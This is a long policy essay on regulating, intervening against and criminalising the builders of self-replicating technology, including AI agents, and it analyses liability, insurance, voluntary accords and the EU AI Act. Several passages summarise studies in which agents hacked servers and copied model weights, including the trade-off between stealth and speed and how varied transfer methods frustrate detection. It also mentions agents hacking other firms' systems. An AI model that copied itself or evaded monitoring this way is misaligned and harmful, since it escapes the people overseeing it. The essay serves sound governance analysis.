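# Overseeing the builders of dangerous self-replicating technology: regulation, state intervention and criminal law

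## Why a device that copies itself is hard for the law

A self-replicating device is anything people make that can produce working copies of itself. Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without human help, have done this for decades, and engineered microbes do it in laboratory flasks. Molecular assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom, including more assemblers, remain hypothetical. The newest examples are AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and acts through software tools. Under the right conditions, an agent can copy the model's weights, the numbers that define the model, onto another computer and start the model there.

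Suppose a company, or one person with a rented server, is building a useful device that can copy itself. The builder means no harm. The device may well be a general-purpose technology, with so many good and bad uses that nobody can identify its dangers from any single intended use. Once it has escaped or been released, it may be impossible for anyone, even the builder, to recall it. What should the builder have to do beforehand? When may the state step in? Which of the builder's acts, if any, should be crimes?

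The hard cases for the law are devices that can find what they need to copy themselves without their owner, and that copy faster than people can collect them. Copying by itself is no reason for alarm. Freitas and Merkle, two nanotechnology researchers, point out in their survey of the field, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), that people have always lived with replicators such as horses, bacteria and viruses. They even count the livestock that a charity gives to poor families as a safe self-replicating technology, and they expect humanity's record of managing such things to hold. That seems right for replicators like goats, which need pasture, a mate and five months to reproduce, and which their owner can fence in.

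### The arithmetic of a release

Much of safety law is based on quantity. Ten litres of spilled solvent do roughly a tenth of the damage of a hundred, so regulators set limits in litres, and a manufacturer with a faulty batch recalls the batch. But if a device copies itself, the number that first escape hardly matters, because even a few can make many more.

If one device escapes and the number of devices doubles every day, there will be 2ᵗ of them after t days: 1,024 on day 10, about a million on day 20 and about a billion on day 30. If a thousand escaped instead, there would be about a billion by day 20, so defenders would have ten fewer days to respond.

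Now let a clean-up crew remove 100,000 copies a day, each day before the doubling.

| | Crew starts on day 17 | Crew starts on day 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at the start | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| After the first removal | 31,072 | 162,144 |
| After the next doubling | 62,144 | 324,288 |
| After the second removal | 0 | 224,288 |
| After the next doubling | 0 | 448,576 |

Suppose the number of devices doubles every day and a crew can destroy 100,000 a day. If N copies exist one morning, 2 × (N − 100,000) exist the next, so the number falls only when N is below 200,000. Left alone, one device on day 0 becomes 131,072 by day 17 and 262,144 by day 18, so the crew must start by day 17. A second crew of the same size extends that deadline by one day, and ten crews extend it by three. After the deadline, no penalty on the builder, however heavy, changes the outcome.

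Real replicators eventually stop doubling because they run out of hosts, food or machines, and their speeds vary widely. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect a doubling time of days for a small model that spreads over household gadgets. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study from the research group Palisade, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy between well-equipped servers, and compared this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder. At one doubling an hour, a million copies would take twenty hours. Growth would probably slow long before that, because few servers on the open internet have the right hardware.

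### One careless builder, and perhaps a penniless one

If each of 100 careful builders has a 1% chance of a release in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one release that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten builders it is about 10%. A car maker that fits bad brakes endangers the people around its own cars, and most drivers stay safe if the other makers are good. But a device that copies itself can spread widely from a single release, and the other builders' care protects nobody from it. Raising the average standard of an industry therefore does little if the worst builder stays as bad as before.

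The builder may also be unable to stop the device. A court can order a factory to stop production, but once a self-replicating device is released, its copies make more copies without the builder.

The builder may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is $1 million. If it considers only its own finances, it will reject a $2 million safeguard that would remove the risk. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The threat of a lawsuit still gives it some reason to take care, but far too little.

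### What each replicator needs

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that no organism builds itself from nothing, in answer to the objection that language models cannot count as replicators because they depend on machines they did not make. A virus relies on its host for its entire copying apparatus, and people need mates and amino acids. This dependence helps the law, since whoever controls what a device needs has some control over the device.

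| Device | What it needs in order to copy | How people detect it | Whether anyone can recall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worm | Networked computers with a flaw it can exploit | Unusual traffic, slow or failing machines | Not usually from one place; owners clean and repair their machines one by one |
| Engineered microbe | Nutrients and suitable conditions, or a living host | Illness, sampling, genetic sequencing, often after a delay | Rarely; drugs, vaccines or quarantine may contain it |
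| Molecular assembler (hypothetical) | Raw material, energy, instructions | Depends on the design | Yes, if it needs a signal or ingredient that the builder controls; otherwise perhaps not |
| AI agent that copies its weights | A computer with enough memory, and software to run the model | Very large file transfers, unusual processor use | Not from one place; someone must disable every copy |

Builders can design a replicator to depend on something outside itself. Freitas and Merkle describe a "broadcast architecture", in which replicators carry no blueprint and stop copying when outside instructions stop. A "vitamin" design needs an ingredient not found in nature. The field's voluntary safety guidelines recommend both. Built-in vetoes have been less reliable. Freitas and Merkle report that genes meant to stop modified crops from crossbreeding had only limited success. An AI agent that carries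 its own weights is nearly the opposite of a broadcast design. Air and colleagues note that once such an agent has copied itself to another machine, the copy needs nothing from the original machine.

Microbes mutate as they replicate, so the strain that doctors end up fighting may differ from the one that escaped. A copied weight file is exact, and Hintze argues that a model which replicates this way cannot evolve. This is partly reassuring, because every copy shares the same weaknesses. But models with identical weights can still behave differently on different machines. The agents in the Palisade experiments chose different transfer methods and set up each copy differently, which makes them hard to catch by looking for a fixed pattern.

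Hintze thinks the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because the model is so big, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that, according to the Anthropic study, a spreading model has to choose between speed and stealth, and that several gigabytes arriving at a newly infected device are noticeable. A transfer of that size would be very unusual for a smart oven but routine in a data centre.

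Some engineers doubt that self-replication is the right thing to watch. *Self-replicating machines and risk*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, compares two imaginary desktop factories. One turns bottled gas into tiny standard blocks and assembles them into products. The other only assembles blocks that its user buys. The block assembler could fairly easily copy itself and the full factory could not, yet the full factory does far more, can build a block assembler, and would be more valuable to a hostile government. The post concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a test of risk. Merkle disagrees. In a passage that the Foresight Institute also publishes, he wants regulation for systems that copy themselves and no more than normal concern for devices that cannot.

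The example is a good one, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the post draws. Neither factory can run out of control, because both depend on supplies from a shop. The serious accident risk comes from a device that both copies itself and finds its own supplies. The post's objection does hold for misuse, because a law that covered only self-copying machines would miss the full factory, which is a precursor to the dangerous device.

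### What tests of AI systems have found

The evidence has changed fastest for AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models with RepliBench, a set of tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

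The same report judges the models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would have to string many of them together without anyone noticing. Models did best at the early steps, getting money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones, installing themselves and staying installed. At the time, UK AISI had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously, though agents have since misbehaved in other ways, as its *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes. UK AISI infers that a model that cannot do RepliBench's component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but that a model that can do them all might still fail to.

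In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out the whole process. The agents had to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the copy running. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. Neither model has access to its own weights, so both installed an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, instead of copying themselves. But a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied its own weights in a third of its runs. In a separate trial, it spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction.

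The researchers gave each target server one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and they told the agents where to look. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI running out of control than about criminals using such agents. The two pose different legal problems, because a criminal has intent for prosecutors to prove.

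In the newest study, from Anthropic in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman found that a model with nine billion parameters (the numbers in its weight file) could get a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, completed the sequence on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. However, it installed a much smaller model on those devices, while GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server. The models that can complete the sequence are therefore still too large to run on cheap devices.

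Zhou and Freeman expect small models to close that gap by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw in the study "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told reporters that the likelihood is unknown, but neither zero nor certain. Martin's suspicion is reasonable, and a trend extrapolated to a date a few months away is weak evidence. But UK AISI, which sells no models, also found rising scores. Because laws take years to pass, a legislature that starts drafting now should probably not count on AI agents still being unable to do this when its act comes into force.

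### The tools the law has

The available tools differ mainly in when they apply. Prior regulation imposes duties before any harm occurs, such as registering a project or testing the device. A licence is a strict form of prior regulation, an official permission without which the activity is unlawful. An emergency order requires someone to stop, secure or switch off a device at once, without waiting for a full trial. It usually needs an intervention trigger, which is a defined event or measurement that permits or requires the state to act. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Criminal law punishes people, mostly after harm has happened, but a legislature can also create an endangerment offence, which makes it a crime to create a serious risk whether or not harm follows.

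If the device doubles daily, the damage is more than anyone can pay for by the time liability applies. An emergency order to the clean-up crew works if it comes by day 17. Prior regulation can work before day 0, but only on builders the regulator knows about, and it burdens careful builders as well as careless ones.

For most serious crimes the prosecution must also prove a mental element, the state of mind behind the act. An engineer might connect an untested device to the internet, and it might then spread to hospital computers and make them fail. If she wanted that to happen, she acted with intention. If she wanted only publicity but was practically certain that it would happen, she acted with knowledge. She was reckless if she saw an unjustified risk and took it anyway, and negligent if she never noticed a risk that a reasonable engineer would have seen. Under strict liability she is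 responsible without proof of any fault.

A self-replicating device does the same damage whether its builder acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently. When the builder is honest and the device is useful, the fault will nearly always be recklessness or negligence, as with the author of the 1988 Morris worm, who misjudged how fast his program would copy itself. Recklessness can be hard to prove with a new kind of device, since the engineer can say that nobody knew the risk. This is one way prior regulation helps the criminal law, because a test result in the builder's files makes it much harder to plead ignorance.

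It also matters whether the builder is a person or an institution. A company has an address, bank accounts, staff who may talk and a business to lose, so inspectors can visit it and regulators can fine it. But it cannot be imprisoned, and what it knows is divided among its staff. If one engineer saw the warning and a manager who never read it approved the release, perhaps no single person had the state of mind that the offence requires. An individual can go to prison but may have no money, no licence to lose and no known address. Training the most capable AI models still takes a large institution, but running a replicator may not. The smaller models in the Palisade experiments ran on a single processor that rents for one or two dollars an hour. Rules for large companies could cover the makers of the strongest models and miss the person who downloads a weaker one and releases it.

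People who agree on all of this still disagree about what to do. Some think existing law and voluntary rules are enough. Others would require developers to disclose what they are building, test it and submit to outside audits, but not to get permission first. Some would go further and require a licence to build such a device. Those with the strictest view would ban building one, at least until someone can show how to keep it under control.

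## The view that existing law and voluntary rules are enough

People who hold this view think that the law already punishes most of the harm a self-replicating device could do, and that the drawbacks of new powers over builders would outweigh the benefits. They can think this while accepting that such devices are dangerous. Someone who sends out a program to break into hospital computers, steal or kill commits a crime whether or not the program copies itself, and victims can also sue. Supporters of this view say a new statute would mainly add an official who would have to make decisions about a technology that its builders understand better.

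The Trump administration has made this view US policy. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The statutes it names, on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, all predate today's AI, and the order creates no new offence. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, asked governments at a G20 meeting in September to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. He said companies should take responsibility for building safely.

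At that meeting, ministers of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, endorsed the *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under the principles, governments should apply existing sector rules where appropriate and confine new regulation to gaps that existing law cannot adequately fill. The adopted text has no clause against creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although Business Standard reported that it did. The principles are non-binding, and the ministers' accompanying statement leaves each G20 member free to make its own policy, so the EU could support them while keeping its binding AI law. The endorsement is good evidence that governments want light rules, but weaker evidence that they think existing rules are enough. The principles allow new rules for novel problems, which arguably include a device that nobody can recall.

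### Why its holders distrust new powers

Engineers who work on a device every day see failures that regulators never hear about. Regulators also have a stronger incentive to delay than to approve, because newspapers will blame them for approving a machine that kills people but seldom for delaying one that would have saved them. The Carolina Principles therefore recommend that governments take into account the benefits lost when adoption is delayed or forgone. They also recommend regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which an official suspends some rules and learns from what happens.

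The builder does know more, which enables it to take care, but whether it has enough reason to do so depends on what it stands to lose. Sandboxes suit a delivery drone or a payment app, but a sandbox for a device that copies itself has to be sealed, because a failed trial could release the device.

Rules may also target the wrong design. Lewis's *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* describes how this happened in nanotechnology. Early writers imagined swarms of microscopic assemblers that copied themselves. During the 1990s, designers concluded that larger factories of specialised machinery would be far more efficient. Yet the field's voluntary guidelines, first drafted in 2000, concentrated on self-replication, and the 2006 version still prohibited autonomous replicators. Martine Rothblatt, a commentator on the guidelines, found that nearly half of them dealt with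 self-replication in some way. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added that a defence against malicious replicators might need to self-replicate, so a flat prohibition would outlaw that defence too.

The drafters were right about accidents but neglected misuse. That mistake did little harm, because the guidelines were voluntary and nobody could build an assembler. A statute with the same emphasis would have been harder to change.

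The fear of state power is more serious. In a passage that Lewis quotes, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler predicts that governments will eventually find terrorism easy to suppress, and that the hard part will be stopping them from suppressing much else. Even the current US administration, which says it dislikes AI regulation, has used its existing powers. Business Standard reports that it briefly imposed export controls blocking foreign access to Anthropic's technology. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the G20 meeting, says that the administration temporarily halted two Anthropic models in June on safety grounds. Supporters of existing law can cite these episodes as proof that the state is not helpless. But the episodes also suggest that declining to write new rules does not stop the state from intervening,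 and may only make its interventions unpredictable.

### A decentralised alternative

The most developed version of this view is in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann. They want to reduce the dangers of advanced nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level in all intellectual tasks) without giving any one institution control. They argue that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people, firms and machines with conflicting aims that mostly deal with each other voluntarily. In their view, whatever safety it has comes from the fact that nobody can dominate it. They would rather add many AI systems to it, each able to check the others, than trust a single authority or a single well-designed AI. Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers aimed to avoid tyranny rather than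 to design the best possible government.

For computers, their main remedy is to harden the targets. This fits self-replicating programs well, because a worm needs machines with flaws. Suppose each copy of a worm would make two more before someone removed it. If 60% of machines were immune, and the worm picked its targets at random without making extra attempts, each copy would make only 0.8 more on average, and the outbreak would die out without anyone needing to know who built the worm. Peterson and colleagues add that if a program's security rests on a mathematical proof, a cleverer attacker gains nothing. Their best example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has such a proof and has withstood a full-scale simulated attack. However, the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as designed.

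Getting people to install such software is difficult. Peterson and colleagues say that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that widespread adoption becomes very unlikely if a security mechanism costs even 3% more than the insecure alternative. Voluntary action has therefore largely failed to solve this problem in half a century. They cite a good precedent for gradual improvement, but it relies on regulation. Building codes require owners to reinforce old buildings against earthquakes whenever they renovate.

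Their plan for nanotechnology needs even more authority. They think that preventing biological attacks by ordinary monitoring would take something like a pervasive surveillance state. Instead they propose a network of automatic watchers that reveals information to people only when it detects a sign agreed in advance. The watchers would also monitor each other and take immediate physical action against any that malfunctioned. The authors describe the result as an effective monopoly of force, and admit that whichever side could deploy its system first might be tempted to strike, a problem to which they see "no simple answer". Their plan supports dividing power carefully, which is very different from claiming that existing law is enough.

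### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

Supporters of self-regulation can point to a success. In 1972 biologists reported that they could cut up DNA from virtually any organism and splice the pieces into new molecules. This recombinant DNA copied itself in huge numbers inside bacteria. According to Lewis, some scientists worried that genes from a cancer virus might multiply in human gut bacteria.

In 1974 a committee of prominent scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. The committee had no power to enforce this request. It also called for an international meeting, which reporters attended, in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

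Over three days the scientists worked out two kinds of barrier. Physical containment meant specially equipped laboratories, procedures and training. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could survive only in a laboratory, and carrier DNA that could multiply only in chosen hosts, which is much the same idea as the "vitamin" design for nanotechnology. The more hazardous an experiment seemed, the stricter the containment it needed, and the pause could end on those terms.

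In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines and made them a condition of its grants, so a university laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. As evidence of safety accumulated, the NIH loosened the rules, until some experiments that had once needed special containment could legally take place in a basement. As of 2009, Lewis knew of no documented hazard to public health from recombinant DNA in the 34 years since the meeting.

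Lewis thinks Asilomar worked because the organisers stuck to one question that science could answer: what containment would make the experiments acceptably safe. They left out biological weapons, gene therapy, patents and genetically modified food. He believes a wider agenda would probably have delayed the research greatly and might have ended biotechnology at its start. Critics later complained that scientists had made public policy without involving the public.

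Other conditions helped too. Relatively few people could do the experiments, and they mostly belonged to one profession. The pause lasted only months, and hardly anyone had a product to sell. Above all, most American researchers in the field depended on NIH funding. The rules that lasted were voluntary only for those who could do without that money, which weakens the common claim that Asilomar proves voluntary rules work.

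The NIH's conditions did not bind companies that used their own funds, though these companies could choose to follow the guidelines. In the late 1970s, Congress considered bills that would have covered private laboratories as well, but passed none of them. Like those firms, the leading AI companies of 2026 compete and spend private money, and no single funder can cut off their funding. A government could attach safety conditions to its own AI contracts, but these would bind only companies that wanted its business.

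Asilomar is also a limited precedent because most of the scientists involved suspected, correctly, that the danger was small. It shows that experts will accept a short delay when they are unsure, but nobody found out whether the arrangement would have held if one laboratory had discovered an organism that was both very profitable and very dangerous.

### The voluntary rules of 2026

The June executive order is the US government's nearest equivalent. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". The order invites developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and to help choose those partners. Press reports usually describe this, slightly inaccurately, as 30 days before public release. Developers may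 decline, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or advance clearance.

Even this was almost too much for the president. According to Newsday (2026), he had postponed the signing less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested period was 90 days in an earlier draft. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a post on Goryachev's personal blog (2026), says that officials went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The government did not publish the framework, and in September an open letter from the advocacy group ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), urged the president to publish it.

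Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since a published test of hacking ability would help hackers. There is less reason to hide the terms on which companies take part, because outsiders cannot judge a voluntary system without knowing what the companies agreed to do. The order's scope is also narrow. Its tests measure hacking ability, so they would catch some AI agents capable of spreading, but the order does not cover engineered microbes. And because the 30 days come before a planned release, a model could still escape from its developer's computers before the government had seen it.

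On 29 September the president and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company undertakes to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and preventing models from hacking into systems;
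- give an internal team the power to check these controls and see that problems get fixed;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the reports.

The control against unintended hacking matters for self-replication because an agent that breaks into other machines has taken the first step towards copying itself onto them. But the Accord has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the president called it "morally binding" and that the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended without signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its message to the companies as "police yourselves". If an auditor finds that the controls do not work, the report goes to the company's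 board, and nobody outside the company can enforce a remedy.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date. These arrangements were still plans, and no audit had yet tested whether they work.

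The Accord may matter more in court than in Washington. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If the largest developers all hire outside auditors, a developer that does not will find it harder to deny that it was negligent. This is the strongest argument for voluntary rules, because it gives them force through existing liability law, though how much force depends on how much a builder can lose in a lawsuit.

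### What liability can deter

Even a large firm can be judgment-proof. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. A $1 billion precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the company's expected loss by only $50 million, so a company that looked only at its own finances would decline it.

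The same company would take good care to prevent smaller accidents. If it faces a 1-in-100 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, it bears the whole expected loss of $100 million because it can pay in full, so it will spend $20 million to halve that loss. Liability works for harm up to roughly the value of the firm, which probably covers most of what AI companies will ever do wrong. Defenders of existing law can add that executives do not want to kill people and that companies want to protect their reputations. Both points are fair, though the $100 billion already includes the value of the company's reputation.

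These sums also assume that the victims win. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that they often might not. Courts generally hold defendants liable only for harm of a kind they could have foreseen, even under strict liability, and some machine-learning systems behave in ways that nobody could have predicted. Developers can hardly call self-copying unforeseeable, though, now that researchers have published tests in which agents copied models onto other machines. Victims must also show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, which may be hard if thousands of copies are running and nobody can tell who released the first one.

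### Insurance, punitive damages and funds

One reply is to require builders to buy liability insurance. If the insurer sets premiums by risk, a precaution pays for itself through a lower premium, even if the builder could never have paid the claim. In the example, the precaution cuts the chance of disaster by 1 in 2,000, so it lowers the premium by 1/2,000 of the harm covered.

| Harm that the company or its insurer must pay for | Expected saving from the precaution | Worth $1 billion to the company? |
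|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (no insurance) | $50 million | No |
| $500 billion | $250 million | No |
| $2 trillion | $1 billion | It breaks even |
| $10 trillion (all of it) | $5 billion | Yes |

Compulsory insurance would therefore have to cover $2 trillion before this company had a financial reason to buy the precaution. No insurer has that much money, so the insurer would be judgment-proof too. It would also have to price an event that has never happened. Smaller compulsory policies would still do some good, since an insurer with money at stake will send its own experts to look at the project. But the person with a rented server would not buy one. Someone would have to check that every builder has a policy and stop those who do not, and such a system starts to resemble licensing.

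Another idea is to make builders pay for near misses. In a case about a small accident, a court could add punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish and deter, to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. Courts may already have an opportunity to do this, as Hindustan Times, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked into other companies' systems.

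Punitive damages for smaller accidents are more promising. Of the $10 billion expected harm in the example, the company already bears $100 million, which leaves $9.9 billion. If the project also has a 1-in-10 chance of a smaller accident that reaches court, punitive damages of $99 billion in that case would make up the difference. If the precaution halves both risks, it now saves the company $5 billion in expected costs, so the company buys it. But $99 billion is nearly everything the company has. If smaller accidents were ten times rarer, the award would have to be $990 billion, which the company could not pay. The method works only when smaller accidents are frequent, and a fast replicator may cause a disaster without any smaller accident first.

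Courts would also have to estimate the probability and harm of a catastrophe that did not occur, and a tenfold error in the probability would change the award about tenfold. In the United States, the Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a near miss that did $1 million of damage would normally support a punitive award of less than $10 million.

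Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer a guarantee fund, paid for at least partly by the AI industry and modelled on the schemes that protect the financial system. It would compensate people quickly when a lawsuit was hopeless because the harm was unforeseeable or the case would cost too much. They oppose stretching strict liability to cover such cases because they think that would punish innovators unduly. The fund is a sensible way to look after victims of moderate accidents.

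A fund paid for by an industry levy would do less to prevent accidents. Suppose that ten companies share equally a levy that matches the industry's whole expected harm. If one of them bought a $1 billion precaution that reduced the total levy by $5 billion, its own share would fall by only $500 million, so it would be better off not buying it. Charging each company for its own risk would solve this, but the fund would then need inspectors who could enter laboratories and judge how dangerous each project was. It would in effect be a regulator, with the same limited knowledge that opponents of regulation cite as an objection.

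### The Illinois shield

One American bill would instead reduce liability. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that the model caused or materially enabled in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. An AI agent that breaks into computers to copy itself closely fits the second description.

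To qualify for the protection, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a transparency report with the model. The bill lists what the protocol has to discuss, such as testing and security, but sets no minimum level of safety. It waives both publication requirements if the developer does not reasonably foresee that the new model differs materially from one it has already evaluated. A developer with a suitable protocol can also qualify by accepting the EU's requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

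There is a reasonable argument for this bargain, because the threat of a lawsuit can be a weak incentive. In the $10 trillion example, it gave the company reason to spend no more than $50 million on the precaution. A legislature might therefore improve safety by giving up that threat in return for published safety plans and government testing. Developers would also know what the law required of them, which Erdélyi and Erdélyi consider important for innovation.

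But the bill's protection starts at $1 billion, and a $100 billion company can pay for a much larger accident than that. Liability works well for accidents between $1 billion and $100 billion, and the bill would remove it for developers who were merely negligent. The company with a 1-in-100 chance of causing $10 billion of harm would see its expected loss fall from $100 million to nothing, so it would no longer have a financial reason to spend $20 million on safety. If its agent escaped through simple carelessness and did damage without seriously hurting anyone, the victims could sue if the damage came to $900 million but not if it came to $1.1 billion.

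## The view that developers should disclose, test and be audited

In July 2026 Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan, whether or not they want protection from lawsuits. From 2028 each must also pay an outside auditor to check every year whether it is following its plan.

Supporters of disclosure, testing and audit laws think the state's first problem is a lack of information. An official who wants to prevent the release of a self-replicating device does not know how many such projects exist, who runs them or which could get out of control. The builders know much of this but have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves. Supporters would therefore require builders to disclose what they are making, test it for dangerous abilities and let outsiders check the results. Builders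 would not need permission to start. Most of the AI law now in force takes this form.

### Why information should come first

Opponents of regulation point out that officials understand the technology less well than its builders do. Supporters of disclosure agree, and conclude that officials should start by asking builders what they know. A licensing law has to state what a builder must show to get a licence, and nobody can yet write that list with much confidence for a device that copies itself. A legislature can pass a disclosure law without the list, then use the reports it receives to write one or to decide that it does not need one.

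Disclosure can also save regulators a lot of work. Suppose a country has 100 projects, two of which could produce a device that escapes. A regulator that must approve every project has to study all 100. If each builder instead runs a standard test that catches 90% of dangerous devices and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, the tests will flag about seven projects on average (1.8 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones). Officials can then concentrate on those seven while the others continue. However, the test has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous projects (1 − 0.9²), and a single release could be enough to cause a disaster.

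This approach has unusually wide support. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Sam Liccardo, a congressman from Silicon Valley, believes that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. Developers may like these rules partly because complying costs them little.

The 90% in the example also holds only if the builder runs the test properly and reports the result honestly, even though a bad result could delay its product. A disclosure law therefore needs a second source of information, such as an inspector, an auditor or an employee whom the law protects from dismissal. The regimes now in force differ most on this point.

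### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most demanding disclosure rules in force. These rules cover general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below this threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the systemic risks.

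A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. It must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, and protect the weights from theft. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. Most of the largest Western developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the code, a model copying out its own weights is a security breach, so the five-day deadline applies when an AI agent escapes.

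Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can do so in stages:

- It can demand documents and information, and fine a company for a false or incomplete answer.
- If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts.
- It can ask the company to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk about which the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the market.

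The Commission can fine a company that refuses a request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. These fines are administrative, and the Act does not provide for prosecuting anyone.

By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

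It is less clear how the Act applies before a model is released. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But it also requires companies to assess risks that arise from development, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe should probably assume that the duties apply throughout, while a laboratory that plans to keep its model to itself has a good argument that they never apply.

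### California and New York

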